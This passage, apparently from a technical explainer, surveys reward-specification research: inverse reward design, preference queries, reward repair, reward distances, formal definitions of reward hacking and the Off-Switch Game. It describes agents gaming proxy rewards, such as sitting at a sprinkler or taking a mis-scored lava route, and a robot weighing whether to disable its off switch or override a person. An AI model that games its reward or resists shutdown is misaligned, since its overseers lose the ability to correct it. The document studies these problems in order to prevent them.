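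The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It could only label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and on most maps it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one for the target. Inverse reward design also had to use a linear function of the raw numbers to fit behaviour planned on the classifier's output.

These results support the idea in a simple setting, but they don't measure its drawbacks. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, because the measure counted only contact with lava. The researchers also chose their planner by comparing several on the same two tasks used in the first half of the experiment. They drew the proxies at random or fixed them in advance, rather than having people write them.

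### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, an example given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A worst-case planner ignores probabilities, so it can sacrifice a great deal to avoid a small and unlikely loss. Suppose the red cell in the shortcut has a 99 per cent chance of being a magic carpet worth +10 and a 1 per cent chance of being lava at −5. The shortcut then averages 7.85 and the dirt route −6, but the robot stays on the dirt because the shortcut's worst case is −7.

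The robot's caution also depends on how many candidates it samples, a setting that seems to affect only computing time. With 50 samples, it has a 61 per cent chance of never drawing the one that contains lava, in which case it will take the shortcut. With 500, that chance is below 1 per cent.

Other rules fall between the average and the worst case. One subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. In the original example, the shortcut has an average of −4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the robot crosses the lava if the multiple is below about 0.62 and avoids it otherwise. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule on a small grid where the robot knows the reward of every tile but one. Its prior for the unknown tile has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the robot plans with the average, it crosses the tile, since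 that route is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations, crossing is worth 2.7, so it goes around.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a measure of risk to the posterior at every step of the plan. One common measure averages only the worst part of the distribution. In the example, the robot avoids the shortcut when its average is taken over the worst half of the distribution (−6.9), but takes it when the average covers the worst 80 per cent (−5.0).

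A designer can use such rules to adjust how much the robot gives up for safety, but she still has to choose the setting. The robot will also never learn from caution alone whether the red cell is lava or a carpet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that finding out would require asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Limits and later work

The 2017 method considers only linear reward functions. Its inventors point out that if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wanted. Mindermann and colleagues extended the method to quadratic functions. They also suggest using neural networks in which all the candidates share every layer except the last. Each candidate is a different set of weights on the same learned features, so the robot can still average them.

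A second limit is that the method treats a designer's errors as independent of one another. Ratner and colleagues tested their method on people, which the 2017 study had not done, but they make the same assumption when they combine proxies from several environments by multiplying their probabilities. If Alice wrote a second proxy for another garden with the same two routes and again chose dirt, the probability of C would fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That is right if she judged each garden afresh. But if she believes a slider on her screen sets the reward for grass when it really sets the penalty, both proxies contain the same mistake, and the second gives the robot almost no new information.

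The robot can also be wrong about which proxies were available. Suppose C is true and Alice would have liked the grass route, but her software offered only proxies that lead to dirt. Her choice is then no evidence about the true reward, and each candidate should keep its probability of one third. A robot that believes she could have chosen the grass route will give C a probability of only 2 per cent. The blog post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes research that classifies such errors by whether the person's best option was available to her, included in the robot's model of her choices, or both. The research leaves out cases in which the best option is missing from the robot's model, on the grounds that the robot would notice something it could not do itself and fall back on a safe policy. The robot gets no such warning when it wrongly believes that Alice had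 an option.

The third limit is the number of planning problems to solve. Ratner and colleagues still plan for each sampled proxy, but showed that this is feasible for a robot arm with seven joints. Mindermann and colleagues do all the planning before the designer answers any questions, and keep the normalising constant small by offering her only a few proxies at a time. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which learns from demonstrations, first estimates the long-run value of each action and then deduces the rewards. Calculating long-run values from rewards requires planning, but calculating rewards from long-run values mostly takes subtraction. For example, if an action is worth 0.9 in total and what follows it is worth 0.8 after discounting, its immediate reward is 0.1. On the small grid, the resulting probabilities closely matched those from a slower sampling method.

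None of this shows that the approach works for the most capable systems. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said that existing Bayesian inference methods could not track uncertainty well enough for a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He also said that building such a method into the AI of the time would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He saw more immediate value in using the theory to identify what research was needed, above all on estimating uncertainty about what people want.

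Proxies are also no longer always written by hand. Marklund and colleagues include reward models inferred from human choices. For these models, the original environment is the collection of examples that people judged, so by the same reasoning, the proxy's scores deserve less trust in situations unlike those examples. But a method that has to consider every alternative proxy is poorly suited to large neural networks.

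An approach that needs less computation is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less influence when several estimates of an action's value disagree or when human raters disagree. In grid worlds with simulated raters, this reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent, and safety violations stayed near zero when the ratings contained 10 to 30 per cent noise.

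The method assumes that the error in a reward is limited by the measured disagreement about it. But several models trained on the same examples can all make the same confident mistake about something the examples left out, and several raters can overlook the same danger. The agent would then trust the reward where it is wrong, because the models or raters agree. Inverse reward design doesn't need this assumption for lava, because its uncertainty about lava comes from lava being absent when Alice wrote the proxy.

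## Searching by asking the designer to compare candidates

Inverse reward design gives the robot only one finished proxy to learn from. Mindermann and colleagues instead use a series of questions, called queries. In each query, Alice sees a few reward functions and picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. A program uses her answers so far to choose the next query.

### Two bad flights

Their main example is an assistant that books flights. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Suppose the assistant finds three flights:

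| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Alice's true reward | Price-only proxy | Price-and-stops proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 | −6 | −11 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 | −7 | −7 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 | −8 | −13 |

Alice first gives price a weight of −1, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She notices that the $7 flight is better because it is nonstop, so she gives stops a weight of −5. The assistant now picks the $7 flight, which is the best one, and she thinks she is done. She has forgotten about night flights, and nothing on the screen reminds her. On her next trip, the assistant can choose between two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one by day for $8. It books the night flight, although she would have preferred the day flight, which scores −8 under her true preferences, while the night flight scores −9.

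Inverse reward design would not prevent this. Even if the program knew how much price and stops mattered to her, her proxy would show only that she likes the $7 flight best, which is true for any night penalty below $6. Asking her again for the best reward function would produce the same answer.

Asking Alice to compare two deliberately poor reward functions works better. One penalizes only price, which leads to the $6 flight, and the other penalizes only night flights, which leads to the $8 one. Neither selects the $7 flight because both ignore stops, but Alice can still say which result is less bad, and she chooses the $8 flight. Since both flights have one stop, her answer shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her. The assistant can then choose correctly on her next trip.

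A designer who never errs can give n different answers when she picks the best of n options, but n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) when she ranks them all. For three flights, that is 3 possible answers versus 6. For 100 flights, the best choice conveys at most 6.6 bits and a full ranking at most 525. The ranking conveys less than 525 bits if her reward function is linear with 20 weights, because such a function cannot put 100 flights in every possible order. Collecting a full ranking takes many questions, but the lower ranks matter because her favourite flight may not be available in a new environment.

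### Choosing the next question

The program picks the query with the highest expected information gain, which is

H(answer) − average over the candidates of H(answer | candidate),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward function, because she sometimes errs.

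Suppose there are two equally likely candidates. In the first, Alice doesn't mind night flights, and in the second, she would pay $3 to avoid one. With β = 1 in the noisy-rational model, she would choose the $8 flight over the $6 one 12 per cent of the time under the first candidate and 73 per cent under the second. The first term is then 0.98 bits and the second 0.68, for a gain of 0.30 bits. If she chooses the $8 flight, the probability that she minds night flights rises from 50 to 86 per cent. Asking her to choose between the $6 and $7 flights would gain nothing, because both are overnight and the two candidates predict the same answer. Subtracting the second term also stops the program from asking questions whose answers are uncertain only because Alice would be guessing.

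With a pool of 100 proxies, there are about 75 million ways to pick five, which is too many to check, so the program builds the query greedily. It starts with one proxy drawn at random and repeatedly adds the one that raises the expected gain most, which takes about 400 calculations. In Mindermann and colleagues' tests, this worked as well as choosing the best of 10,000 random queries. After each answer, the program updates the probability of every candidate by the same rule as in inverse reward design, then builds the next query.

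Comparing two functions that differ in many weights can be hard for a person, so the researchers also designed feature queries, in which the program fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the rest while watching how the behaviour changes. For example, it might fix the weight on price at −1 and the weight on stops at 0, and give her a slider for night flights. As she raises the penalty past $2, the assistant switches from the $6 flight to the $8 one, and she leaves the slider where she prefers the result. The program chooses which weights she can move and where to fix the others. It still learns from the behaviour she settles on, so she doesn't have to know the true penalty.

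### What the simulations found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight booking, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on the navigation task with 20 objects. In each experiment, a program that knew the true reward function stood in for the designer and gave noisy answers to 20 queries in one training environment. The agent then planned in 100 new environments using the average of the remaining candidates.

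Small queries beat full inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the program chose them at random. Larger queries were better at the start, because choosing from many options quickly identifies the best behaviour, but after that they provided little further information. Choosing queries by information gain reduced regret much further than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as random queries became less likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Feature queries were effective even with a single free weight.

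The simulated designer suited the method well. Her errors followed exactly the model the program used to interpret them, with the same β, and she was as accurate with long lists as with short ones. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to test real designers next, partly to check their guess that people choose more accurately from a small set.

In the test where the true reward function was quadratic and all the candidates were linear, the program's false confidence looked like success because the queries are meant to reduce entropy.

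### Searching across environments

The designer's answers in one environment give limited information about the intended reward function, however good the questions. Liampas extended the method to batches of environments that the robot encounters in use. The program picks one query for the whole batch, and the designer answers it separately in each environment. The program carries the resulting probabilities over to the next environment and then to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously using what it has learned so far.

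On 12 × 12 grids, the original single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward function. The batch version did identify it. With five environments per batch, it needed 30 answers when each batch had five queries and 15 when each had one. With ten environments per batch, it needed 10 answers, all to the same query. Asking about different environments evidently gave the program more information than asking further questions about the same one. But Liampas lacked the resources to run the strongest query methods from the earlier paper, so the comparison may overstate the batch version's advantage.

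He also tried asking for a single answer per batch, which would save the designer a lot of work, but the probabilities never settled on one function. A reward function may be the best option in one environment and the worst in another, so an overall judgment gives little information about how well it does in either.

In another experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero until then, and the robot reached its best performance after about 40 answers. With six batches of ten answers each, the last features appeared only after 50 answers. The result is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the robot seems to have done well before it had encountered every feature. A possible explanation is that the program was choosing from a finite list that included the right function. Once the known weights match only one entry on such a list, that entry provides the unknown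 weights too.

In these tests, the robot kept to very safe routes while it was still uncertain, so it earned much less reward. Liampas calls the extreme case "blindness to success", in which the robot ignores its goal and stays wherever it is sure of the reward.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the program chooses the environment and the designer can write any reward function. After each version, the program looks for the environment in which her next version would rule out the most candidates. For Alice's assistant, that environment might be the pair of nonstop flights. Alice would see the assistant book the night flight during development and correct the weight before spending any money. If she thinks of a new feature, the program adds it and reinterprets all her earlier versions with the extra weight included.

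The researchers tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. Over four rounds, the program chose the next environment by information gain, by difficulty or at random. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not crashing and not leaving the road, when the program used information gain. Some of the cases the experts rated as the clearest failures broke none of the rules. In several of these, the car nearly crashed. A search for rule violations alone, a common practice in industry, would have missed them.

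### Reward models keep one candidate

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare answers than to compare reward functions. They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the noisy-rational model. This also searches a space of candidates, but it normally returns just one, without probabilities for the others. A score of 2.0 for an answer does not show whether thousands of similar comparisons support it or none.

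*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate the missing uncertainty. A common method is to train several small output layers on top of the same language model and measure how much their scores differ. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so two output layers can agree about every pair while one scores every answer 5 points higher. That gap then looks like uncertainty about what people want. The arbitrary zero point caused trouble for the worst-case planner too. Training can avoid the problem here by keeping the scores centred on zero.

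None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* was best in every test. Starting from a network already trained to judge answers helped more than the choice of method. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

Other work tries to limit the computation needed to maintain a posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) puts a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer, much as Mindermann and colleagues had suggested for neural networks. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the parameters vary in only a few directions, update the probabilities after every answer, and use the uncertainty to choose the next comparison.

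### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

For language models, the evidence on choosing comparisons is mixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model with an algorithm that uses reward uncertainty to select which two responses to compare. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, standing in for people, picked the preferred response in each pair. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched a standard method that used 200,000. The algorithm also updates the model continuously as choices come in, which the standard method does not, so the tenfold saving is not due only to how it selects comparisons. The researchers extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

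*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew answers from 30 models and used a language model to label pairs of them. It matched or beat earlier ways of selecting pairs with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The most successful rules favoured pairs whose answers might differ greatly in quality, rather than pairs with the most uncertain outcome. Selecting by information gain would often reject such pairs, because the program can already predict which answer will be preferred. The pairs that are most useful for training a model may therefore not reveal the most about the true reward function.

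*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection. The experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers think a modern model starts with strong assumptions about what people like and produces varied enough answers that random pairs are informative. They tested one selection strategy, on models with at most seven billion parameters.

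Given these results, the case for active queries is strongest when answers are hard to get and the program starts with little information, as in Alice's case. A model trained on a lot of text about people needs fewer questions about ordinary preferences. Random pairs may still take a long time to reach a rare situation that matters a lot, and average performance on ordinary prompts would hardly show this delay.

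*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats choosing which rater to ask and which question to ask as one problem of experimental design, because raters differ in what they prefer.

A rater may also be unable to choose. Developers commonly discard such cases, but *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "I can't compare these" as an answer. Its model gives each option several scores, such as speed and safety. If one drive beats another by 2 points on both, then with typical settings a rater prefers it about 73 per cent of the time. If it is 2 points better on speed and 2 points worse on safety, she declares the two incomparable about 82 per cent of the time. Such answers reveal where her goals conflict, which a forced choice would hide. However, Drago and colleagues prove that no model with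 the properties they require makes the fitting problem convex, so the search is harder and can settle on a candidate that is only locally the best.

### Repairing a written reward

A designer who has already written a proxy need not start again from nothing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction:

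repaired reward = proxy reward + g,

where g is a neural network that can change the reward for any transition. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. The program then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

One of their tasks is to water tomatoes on a grid. In one cell, a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so an agent trained on the proxy goes there and stays. The reference policy waters three tomatoes and is preferred in the comparisons. A program can account for this preference by raising the reward for those three tomatoes or by lowering the reward for the sprinkler. Ordinary fitting tends to raise the reward for the three tomatoes, and the agent then copies the reference policy without trying the others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty for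 changing rewards on the preferred run, or on pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, so the program mostly lowers the sprinkler's reward. The other tomatoes keep the value the designer gave them, and the agent goes to water them.

The other tasks were traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic task. After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to better behaviour than every alternative on three of the four tasks. On traffic, they tied with a method that learns the reward from scratch by asking about the pairs on which its models disagree most. On the tomato task, that method still failed after 1,800 comparisons. It had learned to reward every step spent in a tomato cell, so the agent stood beside one plant.

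Even with these savings, two rounds of the pandemic task would take a person more than five weeks of full-time work at one minute per comparison. In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers.

The method also depends on the proxy being roughly right. It failed on the tomato task when the researchers started from a random reward function. It can also stop too early, as a small example shows:

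| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 9 |
| Reference | 5 | 3 |

The agent first picks A, which loses to the reference, so the program lowers A's reward below 5. The agent then picks B, which beats the reference, as the proxy predicted. The program therefore makes no further corrections, and the agent never tries C. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case and a version of their algorithm with additional exploration meant to deal with it. They did not use that version in the main experiments because it is impractical for complex rewards.

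A repaired reward can also fail with more training. On the insulin task, agents trained on it for much longer eventually got worse by the true reward. The comparisons had corrected the reward for the behaviour of earlier agents, but longer training led to behaviour that nobody had compared.

### What no query can reveal

Every query in this section compares behaviour in some environment. If Alice sees no overnight flights, candidates that differ only in the night penalty predict the same answers to every question. The expected information gain from asking about night flights is zero, so the program will never ask about them. A slider for the night penalty would not help either, since moving it would change nothing on the screen.

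If the feature is on the program's list, the program remains uncertain about its weight and can look for an environment that contains it. Mindermann and colleagues proposed this as a next step, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* does it for the placement of cars and obstacles. But the search covers only environments that its simulator can generate. The paper acknowledges that the robot can still fail in unanticipated ways if deployment differs drastically from development.

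A feature missing from the list is worse, because no candidate gives it a weight. The program can become certain of one function without detecting that a feature is missing. Liampas's robot learned about new features when they appeared, but its list already had a place for each of them, with a value of zero until then, whereas Alice's robot had no place for lava.

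## How close to the true reward is close enough

After a limited number of questions, Alice has a reward function that is at best nearly right. Before she gives it to a robot, she wants to know how much true reward she could lose because of the remaining error. She could train a robot on the function and watch it, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good function can look bad because the training failed, and a bad one can look good because its errors concern outcomes the robot has no reason to choose. They propose measuring the distance between two reward functions directly.

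### Why comparing the numbers misleads

The simplest way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to square the difference between their rewards for each move, add up the squares and take the square root. This works badly for the robot that can reach the target from the shed across the lawn or by the path. Potential shaping moves its reward function by 7.3 but leaves its choices unchanged. Raising the reward for crossing the lawn from 0.6 to 1 moves the function by only 0.4, but the lawn route is then worth 1 and the path route 0.9, so the robot crosses the lawn.

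Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, standardise both functions before comparing them. STARC is a family of distances, and one version works like this:

1. Pick any fixed policy and calculate V(s), the return from each state s under that policy. Replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) over the next states s′ that the action can lead to.
2. Divide all the results by their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
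3. Measure the simple distance between the two standardised functions.

Step 1 removes shaping and redistribution over next states, leaving how much the robot gains or loses by taking one action and then returning to the fixed policy. If that policy is to follow the path to the target and γ = 0.8, the rewards change as follows.

| Move | Original | Shaped | Lawn raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| shed to path | 0.1 → 0 | 3.1 → 0 | 0.1 → 0 |
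| shed to target, across the lawn | 0.6 → −0.3 | −0.4 → −0.3 | 1 → 0.1 |
| path to target | 1 → 0 | −4 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| path back to shed | 0 → −0.28 | −4.2 → −0.28 | 0 → −0.28 |

The shaped function becomes identical to the original, so the distance between them is 0. The function with the higher lawn reward is 1.1 away, on a scale where a function that reverses every preference is at the maximum distance of 2. A distance that can be zero between two different functions is called a pseudometric, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes pseudometrics as ideal for identifying equivalent reward functions whose numbers differ.

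Gleave and colleagues' earlier distance, EPIC, removes shaping by averaging rewards over states and actions drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions across many moves and converts it into a distance,

√((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for exact opposites. EPIC does not use the environment's rules, so Gleave and colleagues could prove a limit on regret that holds even in environments nobody has tested. The limit is loose, however. On the six-cell grid with γ = 0.8, if every conceivable move counts equally, it is the distance multiplied by 11,520 and by the size of the rewards.

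Because EPIC ignores the rules, it also takes account of moves that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, objects that a learned function's values for such moves are inaccurate because its training data doesn't include them. EPIC can also separate functions that always favour the same behaviour. Suppose a machine has one button that delivers either tea or coffee, and nothing else earns a reward. One function gives 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, and another gives 1 for tea and 2 for coffee. Whatever the odds of each drink, both functions favour pressing the button as often as possible, but EPIC still puts some distance between them.

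### What a small distance guarantees

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. When it is above zero, it limits the damage. Suppose a robot switches from one policy to another because the learned function scores the new one at least as high. Skalse and colleagues prove that

loss of true reward ≤ U × (best − worst) × distance,

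where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest true returns of any policy, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of the distance. They also prove a limit in the other direction: some such switch always loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low regret in the worst case.

The limit on the robot's loss is a share of the whole range of returns, from the worst policy to the best, which may not be what Alice cares about. On the six-cell grid with lava at −10, the best policy is worth 0.6. The worst, which keeps returning to the lava, is worth about −22.8 if the robot survives. If U times the distance is 0.05, the robot can lose at most 5 per cent of this range, or 1.17. That rules out the lava route, which loses 7.9, but still allows the robot to drive on and off the grass forever without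 reaching the target, which loses 0.93.

Skalse and colleagues compared distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a larger simulated task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates put four alternative functions in the right order, from a shaped version of the true reward to its exact opposite. But the estimate for the shaped version was 0.90, when its actual distance was 0, because the method turns all sampling noise into extra distance. Such an estimate therefore can't show that a candidate is close enough, even if it ranks the candidates correctly.

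Alice's more basic problem is that calculating the distance requires the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could spend heavily once on a very good approximation and compare cheaper candidates with it. If the approximation is within 0.1 of the truth and a candidate is within 0.2 of the approximation, the candidate is within 0.3 of the truth. They also suggest grouping functions learned by different methods, since a large cluster is more likely to be right. Grouping helps only if the methods don't all make the same mistake.

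The guarantee also holds for only one environment and one discount factor. A reward function can be at distance zero from Alice's in the garden where she taught it and far from hers in another.

### Proxies that can never backfire

One could ask for a guarantee without any constants, that whenever the proxy reward goes up, the true reward does not go down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies in a given environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

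J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. One function may be indifferent where the other has a preference, but they may never have opposite preferences.

Their example is a robot that cleans the rooms of a house, and two rooms are enough to show how it works. Suppose a clean attic is truly worth 1 and a clean kitchen 2, and the designer's proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and nothing for the attic. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has four possible policies:

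| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| attic only | 1 | 0 |
| kitchen only | 2 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 1 |

Any policy that scores higher than another on the proxy also scores higher on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the attic were worth 3, the pair would be hackable, because the kitchen alone would still score higher than the attic alone on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For robots like this one, the designer can safely leave things out of the proxy as long as their combined value is less than the value of any single thing included.

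Now suppose the robot can choose its actions at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the kitchen, one time in ten, and nothing otherwise earns a true reward of 0.2 and a proxy reward of 0.1 on average. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the same pair of functions is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of reward functions are hackable. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the latest step, and any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

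The two-room example shows why. Each policy is a point in a square whose axes are the probabilities of cleaning the attic and the kitchen. Each reward function divides the square into parallel lines of equally good policies. Unless the two sets of lines run in the same direction, a small step from any point inside the square can increase the expected reward under one function while decreasing it under the other.

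Restricting the robot to good policies does not prevent reward hacking, because a small gain in proxy reward can still come with a larger loss in true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the kitchen 99 per cent of the time, has a true reward of 2.98 and a proxy reward of 0.99. If it gives up the attic to clean the kitchen every time, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 2. But if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking.

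Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and the example supports them. A proxy that gives 1.01 for the attic and 2 for the kitchen is hackable, but following it could lose at most 0.01 out of 3. The definition also counts harmless policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. They note that such policies are unlikely in practice, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They still advise developers to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to check the policy before using it.

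*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a looser definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as an existing driver's, and it is hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. By this definition, the kitchen-only proxy is not hackable if the robot being replaced cleaned nothing. The paper proves that subtracting a penalty from the proxy during training gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same definition for their repaired rewards and prove a theorem that rules out doing worse than the reference policy.

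### Low error in training, high regret in use

Developers usually check a learned reward function on examples held back from training. Skalse and colleagues explain in their work on STARC that this is not enough, because the check shows only that the function is accurate on a particular distribution of behaviour, and optimising the function necessarily changes that distribution.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 recorded runs on the six-cell grid with lava, and only one of them crosses the lava. A learned function scores the other 999 runs exactly right but gives the lava run 1 instead of −7.3. Its average error is only about 0.008. A robot that maximises it takes the lava route every time, because no other route scores as high. On the robot's own runs, the average error is 8.3, about a thousand times larger, and the regret is 7.9.

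Because the robot looks for the function's highest scores, it is more likely to find overestimates than a random sample would be. More data from the old distribution helps only slowly, because it seldom includes the runs that matter. Comparing the trained robot's own runs and then retraining works better, though further training can again lead to behaviour that nobody has checked. Marklund and colleagues cite a theoretical treatment of the problem by Fluri and colleagues (2025), subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

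### Suboptimal or ruinous

Regret compares a policy with the best one available, so it can't show whether a robot has made things better or worse than they were without it. Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the range from the best return to the worst, which puts it on a fixed scale but can give a disastrous outcome a very small regret. Suppose the best possible return is 10, losing everything people have built has a return of 0, and the worst return, which a malicious agent could bring about, is −1,000. Losing everything would then count as a regret of about 1 per cent.

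Marklund and colleagues therefore define catastrophe with two other reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected true return of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as the Minecraft world of random blocks. An agent's expected true return V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

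V ≤ V∅ − η × (V∅ − V⊥).

In effect, η measures how much of the benefit of past and continuing human activity the agent undoes. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its η is tiny.

They calculate the values for a grid of 48 × 48 cells with one place that the designer wants to be near and another that she wants to avoid. Earlier human activity has brought the world close to the good place, and people continue to move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from the expected progress. The orthogonal value is 0. No agent can earn more than 10, since the reward never exceeds 1 per step and γ is 0.9. An agent that earns 9 may be suboptimal, but it is better than no agent. An agent that earns 7 does harm, because it undoes about a tenth of the benefit (η = 0.1). One that earns 3.9 undoes half of the benefit,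 and one that earns 0 undoes all of it.

The argument that the orthogonal value is catastrophic is informal. In Python, a distribution that makes every Minecraft world equally likely takes only 12 symbols to write, apart from the fixed parts of the program. Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything so short could describe a beautiful park, or the giant spider-shaped buildings that a particular player might dread. The ideal city could have the shortest description in a specially invented programming language, but they consider such languages pathological.

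V is an average over the ways a design might turn out. If a method has a nine-in-ten chance of producing an agent worth 9.5 and a one-in-ten chance of producing one worth 0, its average is 8.55. That is above the baseline, so the method is not catastrophic to any degree, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of destroying everything. If nobody can repeat the decision, Alice would want to know that chance as well as the average.

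### When the robot may stop asking

If nobody can confirm that a reward function is close enough to the true one, a robot could allow for the possibility that it isn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot that is unsure of the true reward has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot aims to maximise value for the person, but it doesn't know U, the value to her of the action it is considering. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

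Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its route is worth 5 to Alice and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 − 2 = 2 on average. Waiting for Alice to decide is worth 4 if she knows which is true and chooses correctly, because she stops the robot in the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

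In earlier examples, a robot ignored its uncertainty by planning with the average of its candidate reward functions. That works only when the robot cannot learn anything more. Here Alice's decision, unlike a power cut, is evidence about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

Real people make mistakes, so the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the chance that they are wrong. The table keeps the values of 5 and −10 and assumes, for simplicity, that Alice makes the wrong decision equally often in both cases.

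| Robot's confidence that the route is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if Alice never errs | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 99% | 4.85 | 4.95 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | never |

Overriding a person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with average μ and variance σ², they derive the value of waiting over the next best option:

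Δ = σ² × k − |μ| × P(correction),

where P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess and k measures how strongly her decision responds to the true value of the action. More uncertainty raises Δ, and so does a person whose decisions depend more on what is good for her.

A designer could make the robot extremely unsure of everything, but then it would be of little use. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding uncertainty to make it defer more reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

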